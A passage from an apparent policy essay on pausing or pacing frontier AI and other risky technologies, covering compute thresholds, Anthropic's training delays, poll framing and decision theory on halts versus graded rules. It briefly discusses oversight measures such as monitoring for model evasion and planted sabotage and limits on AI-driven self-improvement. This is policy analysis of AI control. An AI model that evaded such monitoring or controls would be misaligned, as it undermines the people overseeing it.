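The higher figures describe how fast the most efficient developers catch up with abilities that others have already reached, so they exaggerate how quickly the frontier moves. But catching up is what matters for a threshold. The problem is worst for an international treaty, as backslashN noticed, because a plan that relies on watching every large group of chips fails once a small group is enough. MIRI's ban on research into better training methods is meant to prevent this, but it would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a chip register wouldn't record new ideas.

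### Other things to measure

If compute is a poor measure, regulators or companies need another. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. Developers would adopt "common limits" based partly on perplexity. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

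Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that perplexity doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the index, with 137 against 149. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may bring safety problems of its own.

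Anthropic would instead combine measures of what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI is doing, with outside evaluators helping to judge them. This covers more of the danger than any single number but gives evaluators more to argue about. Regulators could use both kinds of measure, as they do for chemicals, where they use a cheap test to decide which substances get an expensive one.

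*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes another approach, in which companies log every job on their chips, auditors check the logs, and a rule caps the share of computing that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% serves customers. A company would keep its chips, and could move them to safety work or sell more access to existing models. Such a cap would slow the race without interrupting the services people use every day. The weak point is classifying the jobs, because work on making a model reliable often makes it more capable too. According to the paper, a basic audit would fail against a company that wanted to cheat, but stronger checks could keep the error to about 6%.

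### Six weeks and fourteen days

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that helped to make "pacing" the industry's preferred word. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for a stop.

That autumn Amodei went beyond general support. In the essay of 30 November, he set out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

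- developers assess the risks of new models;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test them;
- evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee;
- a speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement;
- the government paces the frontier as a whole.

He wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but considered Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate.

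Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much stronger model to improve the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic would start with 14 days, as an experiment, and might lengthen this later. AI is already speeding up this work. According to the article, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

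Making a company wait before it uses a new model delays its research by less than the length of the wait. If the new model lets researchers work twice as fast, then during a 14-day wait they can do with the old model what would have taken 7 days with the new one, so the company loses about a week. It loses time again with each new model, and the losses grow as AI does more of the research. Lifland's group modelled the delay to two milestones, when AI can do all AI research and, later, when it can do nearly all office work. A 14-day wait for each new model would delay the first by a median of about two weeks and the second by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain, and the longer delays are based on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement.

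Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gave a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both claims can be true because Anthropic postponed pretraining but continued the research that improves later models.

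The delay did have other benefits. Anthropic says it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, which could matter a great deal if a thief or a hostile state tries to steal a model. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a broader complaint about earlier temporary measures at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

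Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Staged release is one of the older options in AI. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse in between. Staged release works best when the danger comes from customers. Keeping a model from the public does not help if it might cause harm while the company's own staff use it, or might speed up research beyond what people can supervise.

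Anthropic had thus paused pretraining, general release and the use of new models in research, each for a different length of time, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls pausing infeasible. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the interruption to pretraining as a delay and StanislavKrym's title calls it a pause, and either word fits the facts. Amodei rejects a general halt to development. Most of the campaigners Alexander quotes want a conditional halt that the main powers begin together, which Amodei has not directly rejected.

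### Getting ready to stop

A government can also prepare for a halt without deciding to have one. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the July letter's signatories mainly wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The supporter in Alexander's dialogue similarly suggests that America and China agree in advance on a red line that would start a pause and green lines that would end it, and use the plan only if something alarming happened.

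OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach in July had forced the company to pause its own training, Axios reports. But OpenAI made that decision alone, because there was no agreed threshold for pausing, and nothing obliged other developers to stop or to learn from what OpenAI found.

Preparing for a halt is the easiest option to agree on, since supporters need the tools for it and opponents can hope never to use them. The preparation should not take too long, because MIRI's researchers warn that verification may become impossible as chips spread and feedback loops in AI research speed up. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If he is right that governments move this slowly, they will need to write the plan well before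 the emergency.

### Who says when to restart?

Participants in the AI dispute have proposed many triggers for stopping but have written few conditions for starting again. The 2023 letter gave a date, and the 2025 statement sets two conditions that nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but its announcement sets no standard that outsiders could use to predict the decision.

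Conditions for ending an AI pause are hard to specify, partly because no accepted test shows that a very capable model is safe. The same problem came up over the geoengineering moratorium, where one commentator thought that "enough knowledge" was as precise as anyone could be. But some conditions for AI are already testable. A company could say that it will resume training once outside specialists have spent a month trying to steal its models and failed, or once its monitoring system catches a stated share of deliberately planted sabotage. NIH set a similar condition in 1976, a numerical survival test for weakened bacteria. Pachocki's plan comes closest to setting such conditions because it ties every limit to a milestone, though developers would still have to write the milestones.

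Models that stay inside a company have had less attention than released ones, and the rules for them are limited. European duties depend mainly on putting a model on the market. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Focusing on released models made sense when the main danger was what customers might do with them, but it makes less sense when the worry is that AI will speed up its own development, because that happens before anyone outside has seen the model.

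A pause on release alone could even make this worse. The company would keep using its best model for research, while the public and the government would know less about what it could do. Amodei's principles would partly address this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and by letting the government block either step through a defined procedure. Lifland supports both ideas. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But METR needs a company's consent for such access, and a developer that wanted to hide a dangerous model could refuse.

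## Why do people, the press and committees reduce such choices to two options?

People mostly choose from the options they are given, and in disputes over risky technologies there are often only two. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Habits of mind probably explain part of why choices are reduced to two options, but the wording of questions and the procedures for answering them seem to explain more.

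### How common is it?

Sundaram describes a conventional way of talking about science policy, in which governments either control research strictly from above or leave it alone. On this view the government is a gatekeeper that lets research through or turns it back. Sundaram finds the belief in control from above among physicists and philosophers who wanted a world government after 1945. A more recent example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some future invention could destroy civilisation unless the world had much stronger policing, though he concedes that such policing might not be desirable overall.

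Sundaram describes a pattern but does not count how often it occurs, and examples from the four disputes can't replace a count. The 1974 and 2017 headlines about a "ban" are memorable because they were misleading, and anyone who looks for misleading headlines will find some. To measure the framing, researchers would have to take a random sample of stories on geoengineering, AI or genetic engineering, list the options each one mentions, and compare them with the options people proposed at the time.

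### Sorting evidence into two bins

The psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil argue in *The Binary Bias* (2018) that people tend to sort evidence into two categories and ignore how strong each piece is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes their six studies. In one, 605 people each read 17 claims on a topic and then rated the evidence as a whole. A claim might be, for example, that a new medicine makes hunger twice as likely, or four times less likely.

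The ratings followed what Fisher and Keil call an imbalance score, the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other. Suppose six reports say a medicine makes hunger twice as likely and four say it makes hunger a quarter as likely (invented figures). The imbalance score is 6 − 4 = +2, which suggests more hunger. But a drop to a quarter is two halvings, so if each doubling counts as +1 and each halving as −1, the total is 6 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −2, which suggests less hunger. The same bias appeared when people read bar charts, compared menu prices, or judged which factories emitted more carbon dioxide.

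If people treat evidence about a technology in this way, a report of a slight danger will count as much as a report of a grave one. That could help explain why people call a whole field "safe" or "dangerous", but not why they then see only two things to do about it. The volunteers were adding up evidence, not choosing a policy, and someone who misjudges the average danger of gene splicing can still favour stronger barriers for riskier experiments.

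### The alternative that nobody mentions

People also overlook options that a question leaves out, even obvious ones. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (Frederick et al., 2009), 150 students imagined finding a film they wanted on sale for $14.99. Some chose between buying it and not buying it. For the others, the second option was worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, which has the same result as not buying. In the first group 75% would buy the film, compared with 55% in the second.

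The effect held when the money was real. The team paid 88 students $10 each and offered them a mug for $10 or a simpler one for $3.99. When the description of the cheaper mug included the $6.01 they would have left to spend, the share choosing it rose from 40% to 60%.

Thinking harder did little to bring omitted options to mind. In another study, some of 235 Yale students listed the advantages and disadvantages of a $700 stereo and a $1,000 stereo before choosing. Only 13% of them mentioned other uses for the $300 difference when the question did not remind them of it, compared with 30% when it did. Similarly, a committee may discuss a proposal carefully without ever considering the options that the proposal omits. Refusing to fund a risky experiment frees money and laboratory time for a safer one, but a form that offers only "fund" and "do not fund" does not show this.

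Mentioning an alternative made people more willing to refuse in the shopping studies but less willing to ban in the AI survey. So overlooking alternatives can favour either halting or proceeding, depending on which looks better when people consider only those two.

Organisations narrow their choices too. In *Surprising but true*, the management researcher Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions in American and Canadian companies, charities and public agencies, interviewing the people involved and following each decision for two years. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of them. In 223 cases, they worked only on a solution they had found at the start. Decisions succeeded 56% of the time with a single option and 70% of the time with several.

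Chip and Dan Heath's book *Decisive* popularized Nutt's work as a warning against "whether or not" decisions. A review of the book repeats its claim that only 29% of teams in a 1993 study by Nutt considered more than one alternative. Popular accounts also report that 52% of "whether or not" decisions failed, compared with 32% of the rest. The 1999 article instead compares decisions with one option to decisions with several. Its success rates imply a smaller difference in the same direction, with failure rates of 44% and 30%.

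These figures are poor evidence that considering more options leads to better decisions about dangerous technologies. Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation was still using the result two years later, so a bad idea that managers sensibly dropped would count as a failure. Managers with more time or easier problems may also have been more likely to look at several options. The study is better evidence that narrow choices are normal, including in public agencies, where results were similar.

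It also suggests that managers reduced choices to two options because they feared looking indecisive. Nutt writes that commissioning a study instead of announcing a fix is "often sneered at by the press" and by overseers. An official facing a laboratory accident or a runaway AI agent is under the same pressure, and stopping the work sounds more decisive than sorting projects into groups.

### What happens when a survey offers a middle answer

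Survey researchers can test how leaving out an option affects answers by giving similar groups of people different versions of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this with a question about marijuana laws. Some people could say only whether the laws should be stricter or less strict, while others could also choose to keep them as they were.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews experiments that asked questions with and without a middle answer. Offering the middle answer raised the share who gave it by 10–20% in Presser and Schuman's series and by 15–49% in a series by Kalton's team. Presser and Schuman found that the middle answer drew proportionately from both sides, so the balance between them stayed the same. The balance changed in two of three comparable experiments by Kalton's team. A pollster therefore can't assume that a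 two-option question shows which side is ahead and by how much.

People rarely object when a question's list of answers is incomplete. When Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job and offered five answers, all but 1% chose one of them. When other people answered in their own words, nearly 60% named something that was not on the list. In another experiment, 30% gave an opinion on proposed laws that few of them could have heard of. That share fell to 10% or less when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. A yes-or-no question can therefore create two camps that partly consist of people who have no view.

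Adding a middle answer causes a different problem, because people may use it to mean "I don't know". *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a 2008 survey that asked people in Britain whether the advantages of genetically modified foods outweighed the dangers, then asked those who answered "neither agree nor disagree" what they meant. Only about a quarter of them held a view in the middle, and most of the others had no opinion. The survey's subjects were deliberately obscure, so the problem is probably smaller for AI now. But a middle answer is not the same as support for graded rules, and a pollster has to describe the rules to measure that support.

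### Polls on slowing or pausing AI

Some American polls on the pace of AI have offered only two answers, and others have included a middle one. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and the Fox News poll in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) offered two. A later Fox News poll, described in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), included a middle answer, as did Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

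| Poll | Cautious answer | Middle answer | Faster answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2025 | 77% slowly | Not offered | 23% quickly | Not reported |
| Balara, December 2025 | About 80% carefully | Not offered | About 20% rapidly | Not reported |
| Bevan, early 2026 | About 60% too quickly | About 33% right pace | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% too quickly | 19% right pace | 2% too slowly | 16% |
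| Ortutay and Sanders, autumn 2026 | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow | Not reported |

Polls with two answers make both camps look larger, especially the one that favors speed. About a fifth of Americans appear to want speed in those polls, but only 2% to 8% say that AI is moving too slowly. The gap is also partly due to the questions measuring slightly different things, since a person can want rapid development and think that AI is already developing rapidly. The two Fox News polls show the same gap on the cautious side. If their samples were alike, at least 20% of voters wanted a careful approach but did not think AI was moving too quickly.

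Almost the same share of people said "too fast" in the Pew and AP-NORC polls, though Pew reported 16% as unsure. The shares saying "about right" (27% in the AP-NORC poll, 19% in Pew's) and "too slow" (8% and 2%) differed more. This may be because people who think AI is moving too fast hold firm views while some of the others are guessing, but opinion may also have changed in the roughly seven months between the polls.

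Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025, in which 67% favoured a temporary pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The question described a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, a narrower category than the title's "more powerful AI systems", lasting until stronger regulations are in place.

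The 67% is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute survey. The match may be a coincidence, since the two surveys used different samples and wording, but it fits the idea that people who are asked only to support or oppose a pause imagine the alternative as carrying on with no rules. Kalton and Schuman report that adding "or oppose" to a question usually changes the answers little, while naming a real alternative often changes them a lot.

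Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative offered: 57% chose a ban over a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% chose a ban over one with rules on safety, security and jobs. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center allowed a neutral answer on new data centres nearby, it found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral.

Most voters in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred standards to a ban, and most preferred a ban to nothing, which is a consistent order. The survey never offered all three options together, but anyone whose first choice was a ban should also have chosen it over standards, so a ban could have got no more than about 21% in a three-way question. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported as its headline finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

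Supporters of a pause still have good reason not to accept the 66% to 21% result as a defeat. The standards in the question would require safeguards that prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build such safeguards, so the middle option presupposed a success that nobody can yet promise. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Such a rule would halt that work until companies met the condition, though the question did not call it a ban.

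The 82% figure is probably too high, because some people agree with almost any statement. When Schuman and Presser tested two opposite statements about the causes of crime, 59.6% agreed with the first but only 43.2% disagreed with the second, although the two figures should have matched. The institute also recruited its voters from online volunteers, and its report favours binding oversight. Still, "most voters would pause AI" and "most voters reject a ban" can both be accurate, depending on the alternative voters have in mind.

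### Two sides in the news

Reporters have practical reasons to present a dispute as two opposing camps. Quoting one person who wants to stop a technology and one who wants to proceed protects the reporter from charges of bias and makes the story easier to follow. A scientist who would allow some experiments in weakened bacteria and review the rest in a year disagrees with both, but only on details that take several paragraphs to explain.

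Headlines add to the problem because "ban" is shorter than "pause in new federal funding for some experiments on three viruses". Headlines can be accurate with a few more words and some care, as CBS News showed with its "slow development but not stop it".

Newspapers also give prominence to events that happen on a particular day, such as the start or end of a halt. After 1978, NIH adjusted its recombinant DNA rules about every three months, and few people outside the laboratories would have read a story about each change. Anyone who followed the subject only through the news would have heard much more about stopping and restarting than about the levels of restriction in between, even if every story was accurate.

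These explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from how newsrooms work and from a few examples. A fair test would compare the people reporters quote with those who took part in the dispute, and check whether participants with intermediate positions are quoted less often than the rest.

### Why a graded rule still ends in yes or no

A policy may have many levels, but officials have to decide one case at a time. An agency awards a grant or refuses it, a committee approves an experiment or does not, and an AI training run either uses more than 10²⁵ operations or does not. The policy is still not a choice between halting and proceeding, because a committee can approve an experiment on conditions, such as using weakened bacteria in a laboratory with filtered air, and the next applicant may get different conditions.

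A council can vote only on a motion with fixed wording, so its options depend on what people put into the motion beforehand. The vote becomes a choice between halting and proceeding when the motion covers the whole technology, or when nobody has written conditions before the vote. In Cambridge, a citizens' board spent months working out conditions before the council voted on them in 1977.

If the voters in the AI Policy Institute survey were a council, they would choose standards over the ban by 66% to 21% and over no regulation by 78% to 8%. Standards would therefore win whatever the order of the votes, but only if somebody had drafted and proposed them. Otherwise, the council would choose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. An observer might then conclude that the council wanted to stop AI, when most of its members would have preferred to regulate it.

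Consensus rules also favor inaction. In a body such as the UN Environment Assembly, an intermediate proposal has to be drafted and agreed on, while doing nothing requires neither. Countries that disagree about the details of a compromise can therefore end up doing nothing, even if few of them wanted that.

Reviews of research narrow the choice earlier, because reviewers usually judge the one design a scientist submits. Many ethics committees avoid this by approving a study subject to changes or sending it back for revision. A funder could go further and require a safer alternative design in every risky proposal. It could also test whether the options on the review form affect recommendations, by giving some reviewers only "approve" and "refuse" and others a list that includes "approve with changes" and "fund a safer method instead", then comparing their recommendations on the same proposals.

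### Do laboratory findings apply to disputes that last for years?

Findings about students deciding whether to buy a film may not apply to a biologist who has argued about gene splicing since 1973. People with firm opinions should be harder to sway with a change of wording, and the steady share of people who think AI is moving too fast is weak evidence of this. People close to a dispute also seem able to think of intermediate options. In 1974, Berg's committee sorted experiments into three groups in a single day, and in 2013, two supporters of geoengineering research proposed separate thresholds for small and large interventions.

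More time does not always lead people to consider more options, though. Nutt describes an air-conditioning company that agreed to develop one part of a solar heat pump and spent eight years looking for a material that would work. Like the students with their lists of advantages and disadvantages, its engineers worked hard on the wrong question. Its chief executive never tried redesigning the pump without that part, or looking for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. The company gave up only when energy prices fell.

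Public disputes also differ from experiments because no single person writes the question. Campaigners choose a demand, reporters shorten it, pollsters ask about the shortened version, and politicians read the result. An option could drop out at any step, and people who join later may never hear of it. This is a guess about how small individual habits might add up, since the experiments tested people one at a time. It would explain how specialists could consider several options while the public heard about two.

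It would not explain every case. When NIH suspended gain-of-function projects in 2025, its leaders had a graded option and rejected it.

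## When is a two-way choice a sensible strategy?

Habit, headlines and survey wording explain much of the halt-or-proceed framing, but people sometimes choose it deliberately. A negotiator who could list ten grades of restriction may still ask for a total ban, because everyone understands it at once and cheating is hard to hide. This makes sense when a breach is easy to see, even a small amount of the activity is dangerous, and rivals have strong reasons to cheat. Two other common arguments, that control must come early and that some harm is irreversible, support strict rules for a time but not an all-or-nothing choice.

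### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) used the example of poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides could have limited gas in many ways, such as allowing it only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer than a complete ban. But each would have required them to agree on how much gas could be used, where and when, and enemies who can barely communicate cannot settle such details by guesswork. "No gas" leaves no such details to settle, so each side could expect the other to think of it too.

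The same logic applies to haggling over money. Someone who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and stay there, because an even split is an obvious place to stop. If they go down to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep retreating. Schelling concluded that limits reached without full negotiation must differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree.

The limit in his example did not hold everywhere. Japan used gas in China, which could do little to retaliate, and Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. The limit held on the battlefields of Europe, where each side could recognise a gas attack at once and respond with its own gas. The limit's simplicity probably helped, but so did the fear of retaliation.

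The argument also does not justify total halts in every case. Schelling was writing about adversaries who communicate poorly, and he warned that the simplest limit may be unfair to one side or a needless nuisance to both. People who can talk for days can agree on complicated terms, as the scientists at Asilomar did. A simple limit can also apply to only part of an activity. In the Korean War, the limit on weapons excluded atomic ones, and the fighting continued without them. NIH's 1976 rule against releasing any modified organism outdoors was just as easy to recognise, and it left laboratory work to a graded scheme.

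A limit on the computation used to train an AI model is different, because 10²⁵ operations and twice that number differ only in degree. A court can still enforce such a limit, as it does a speed limit. But Schelling's reasoning suggests that the limit will be under constant pressure between rival states, which have no court above them.

He also thought that a proposal could be useful even if nobody accepted it. Suppose two parachutists are in a plane, not expecting to jump. One remarks that if he had to meet somebody on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is stupid. If the plane fails and they have to jump, both will probably go to the hill, because it is the only meeting place either has mentioned. Campaigners who publish a simple red line for AI or geoengineering may be doing something similar. Governments can ignore the line for years and still turn to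 it in an emergency, when they need to agree quickly.

### A clear rule can be a long one

A ban seems the clearest kind of rule, and researchers and companies often ask for clear rules, but the effort needed to write and apply a rule also matters. The law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when officials settle their content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, whereas a court decides after the fact what a standard, such as "drive safely", required. Rules usually take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to follow and apply.

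Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each project, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and ten hours to apply (invented figures). For 20 projects, the rule takes 1,020 hours and the standard 300. For 1,000 projects, the rule takes 2,000 hours and the standard 10,100. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding initially covered about 20 projects, and by 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 projects that used recombinant DNA. Based on time alone, it made sense to judge the first group case by case and to write detailed rules for the second. But time is not the only consideration when one wrong decision could start a pandemic.

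Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is fixed. NIH's 1976 guidelines were long and complicated, but they gave researchers more certainty than the 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research. Under the guidelines, a researcher could look up the barriers for most experiments in advance, while the order depended on a short phrase, "significant societal consequences", whose meaning officials had to work out later.

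So wanting certainty is a reason to write the rules in advance, whether they have two levels or more. A total ban is easier to inspect, because inspectors do not have to measure quantities. For example, a single canister of a banned gas is enough to prove a breach. But a total ban also stops harmless work.

### Acting before the risks are known

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is young, governments can control it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

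Halting early, before an industry grows up around the technology, solves the problem of control. But a complete halt also prevents people from learning about the harms, many of which appear only through use.

Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that people can correct cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technologies available, preferring options with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones that need special infrastructure. He also wanted society to keep looking for mistakes and to avoid decisions that it cannot take in small steps.

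By this test, a small outdoor experiment in solar geoengineering is acceptable and full-scale use is not, because people who came to regret full-scale use could not stop suddenly without causing rapid warming. Collingridge's advice therefore supports refusing certain very large steps, but not the whole technology.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) compared the dilemma with several decades of experience and found that it was real but often milder than Collingridge suggested. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still produces exhaust that chemists understand, so regulators can act once they have political support. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but they have few operators, and almost everyone accepts strict safety measures with several layers of backup.

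He also counted risky scientific research among the favourable cases, because funders can attach conditions to grants and the researchers mostly know one another. His examples included recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. The second example now looks premature, because he was writing during the 2014 funding pause and the government has rewritten the rules several times since. He acknowledged that the good outcomes so far might be luck.

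Parson expected the most trouble from technologies such as artificial intelligence and climate engineering, where one name covers activities that differ greatly in risk. He warned that arguments about the name tend to polarise, and that a rule covering everything under it will stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a two-way choice about "AI" or "geoengineering" as a whole.

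He recommended controlling high-stakes technologies earlier and more strictly than the evidence alone would justify, if necessary by restricting research, and giving regulators the power to tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. He admitted that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts. The power to loosen controls is also useful only if regulators use it promptly, which NIH did not do after the 1977 Falmouth meeting.

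### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) explained why it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision. They considered whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still decide to dam it later, but it cannot undo the decision once the land is flooded. If the government may learn more in the meantime, preservation is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would show.

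Suppose that a modified insect cannot be recalled once released. It is equally likely to be harmless, bringing a gain of 10 for each year in the wild, or harmful, bringing a loss of 6 a year. The average gain is therefore 2 a year. Over two years, the choices compare as follows (invented figures).

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never release it | 0 |
| Release it now | 4 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release it | 2 |
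| Wait a year, find out which kind it is, and release it only if harmless | 5 |

Waiting and learning is better than releasing the insect now, though releasing it now also looks worthwhile. Waiting without learning is worse than releasing it now, and a permanent ban is the worst choice in the table. The possibility of learning raises the value of waiting from 2 to 5, and economists call this difference of 3 the quasi-option value.

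The argument therefore supports a moratorium only if the delay is likely to produce useful knowledge. It would not apply if the insects could be recalled, since releasing them at once and withdrawing them after bad news would be worth 7. A moratorium also would not help if the only way to learn about a technology were to use it. Scientists could test a modified insect in cages first, but no small test can show what decades of artificial cooling would do to the monsoon.

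Research can also be irreversible. Nobody can withdraw a published recipe for a more contagious virus, so a funder might reasonably wait before paying for the experiment that would produce it. But a moratorium that also stops harmless research, such as studies of laboratory accidents, prevents the learning that makes waiting worthwhile.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Herzog and Parson note that reflecting sunlight could not undo slow changes such as the loss of ice sheets. If reflecting sunlight could prevent that loss, it would have to start before the ice had gone. A government would then risk irreversible harm whether it acted or waited.

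### The risks of stopping

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this a general objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a principle forbidding anything that might cause serious harm gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction can both cause serious harm, so the principle would forbid both.

Energy is a good example. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people quickly, and he uses a projection of 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Three such accidents a year would therefore kill about 12,100 people, fewer than coal did. He wrote that replacing coal with Soviet-style reactors would save thousands of lives, even counting accidents, but on the 2010 figure it would save only about 1,100. An earlier United Nations estimate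 of 10,000 deaths from Chernobyl would reverse the result, and he left out the land that people had to abandon. His general point still holds, because real reactors have a far better record than three Chernobyls a year, and a country that rejects nuclear power and burns coal instead is not being cautious.

Even an emergency precaution can cause deaths. The evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan kept public exposure to radiation so low that Parson puts the expected radiation deaths at about zero, but the disruption killed about fifty elderly or ill people.

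Choosing between halting and proceeding is easier when a technology's harms clearly outweigh its benefits, or the reverse. *A preliminary framework for understanding the governance of novel environmental technologies* (Rabitz, Feist and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which did far more harm than good and which governments agreed to phase out. Solar geoengineering and gene drives are harder cases because each might cause environmental damage or prevent it. Precaution applies to both possibilities, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to restrict the technology or develop it. Rabitz and colleagues warn that governments in this position tend to drift, without controlling the risks or gaining the benefits.

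Sunstein's objection refutes the argument that uncertainty alone justifies a halt. But one risk may still be much larger than the other, and Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes. A halt is easiest to defend when little would be lost by stopping, for example when a safer experiment would answer the same question.

### Who gains when the middle is missing

Leaving out the intermediate options can also be a tactic. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes, such as those on school budgets, in which one group writes the only proposal and everyone else must take it or leave it. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a default, which in some places was zero. Many voters will accept an extravagant budget if the alternative is no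 school, and the official can get a larger budget passed when the default is worse for voters.

The same reasoning applies to a dangerous technology. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total halt). The deciding voter, whose side always wins, prefers 4 and dislikes a rule more the further it is from 4 in either direction.

Suppose policy runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total halt), and the voter's ideal is 4. If the default is 0, a halt loses because it is 6 points from the ideal, while the default is only 4 points away. Any rule between 0 and 8 is closer to the ideal than the default, so it wins. If the default is a halt, any weaker rule wins, even a rule at 1 or no rules at all, because it is less than 6 points from the ideal.

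| Default | What the proposer wants | Best move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules (0) | A total halt | Offer a rule just below 8 | Almost 8 |
| No rules (0) | No rules | Offer nothing, or only a total halt | 0 |
| Total halt (10) | A total halt | Offer nothing | 10 |
| Total halt (10) | No rules | Offer no rules as the only alternative | 0 |

When there are no rules yet, opponents of regulation gain if the only alternative is a total halt. Supporters of a halt lose by insisting on it, because they end up with no rules (0) when they could have had a rule at nearly 8. Insisting makes sense only if they think a rule at 8 would be about as dangerous as none.

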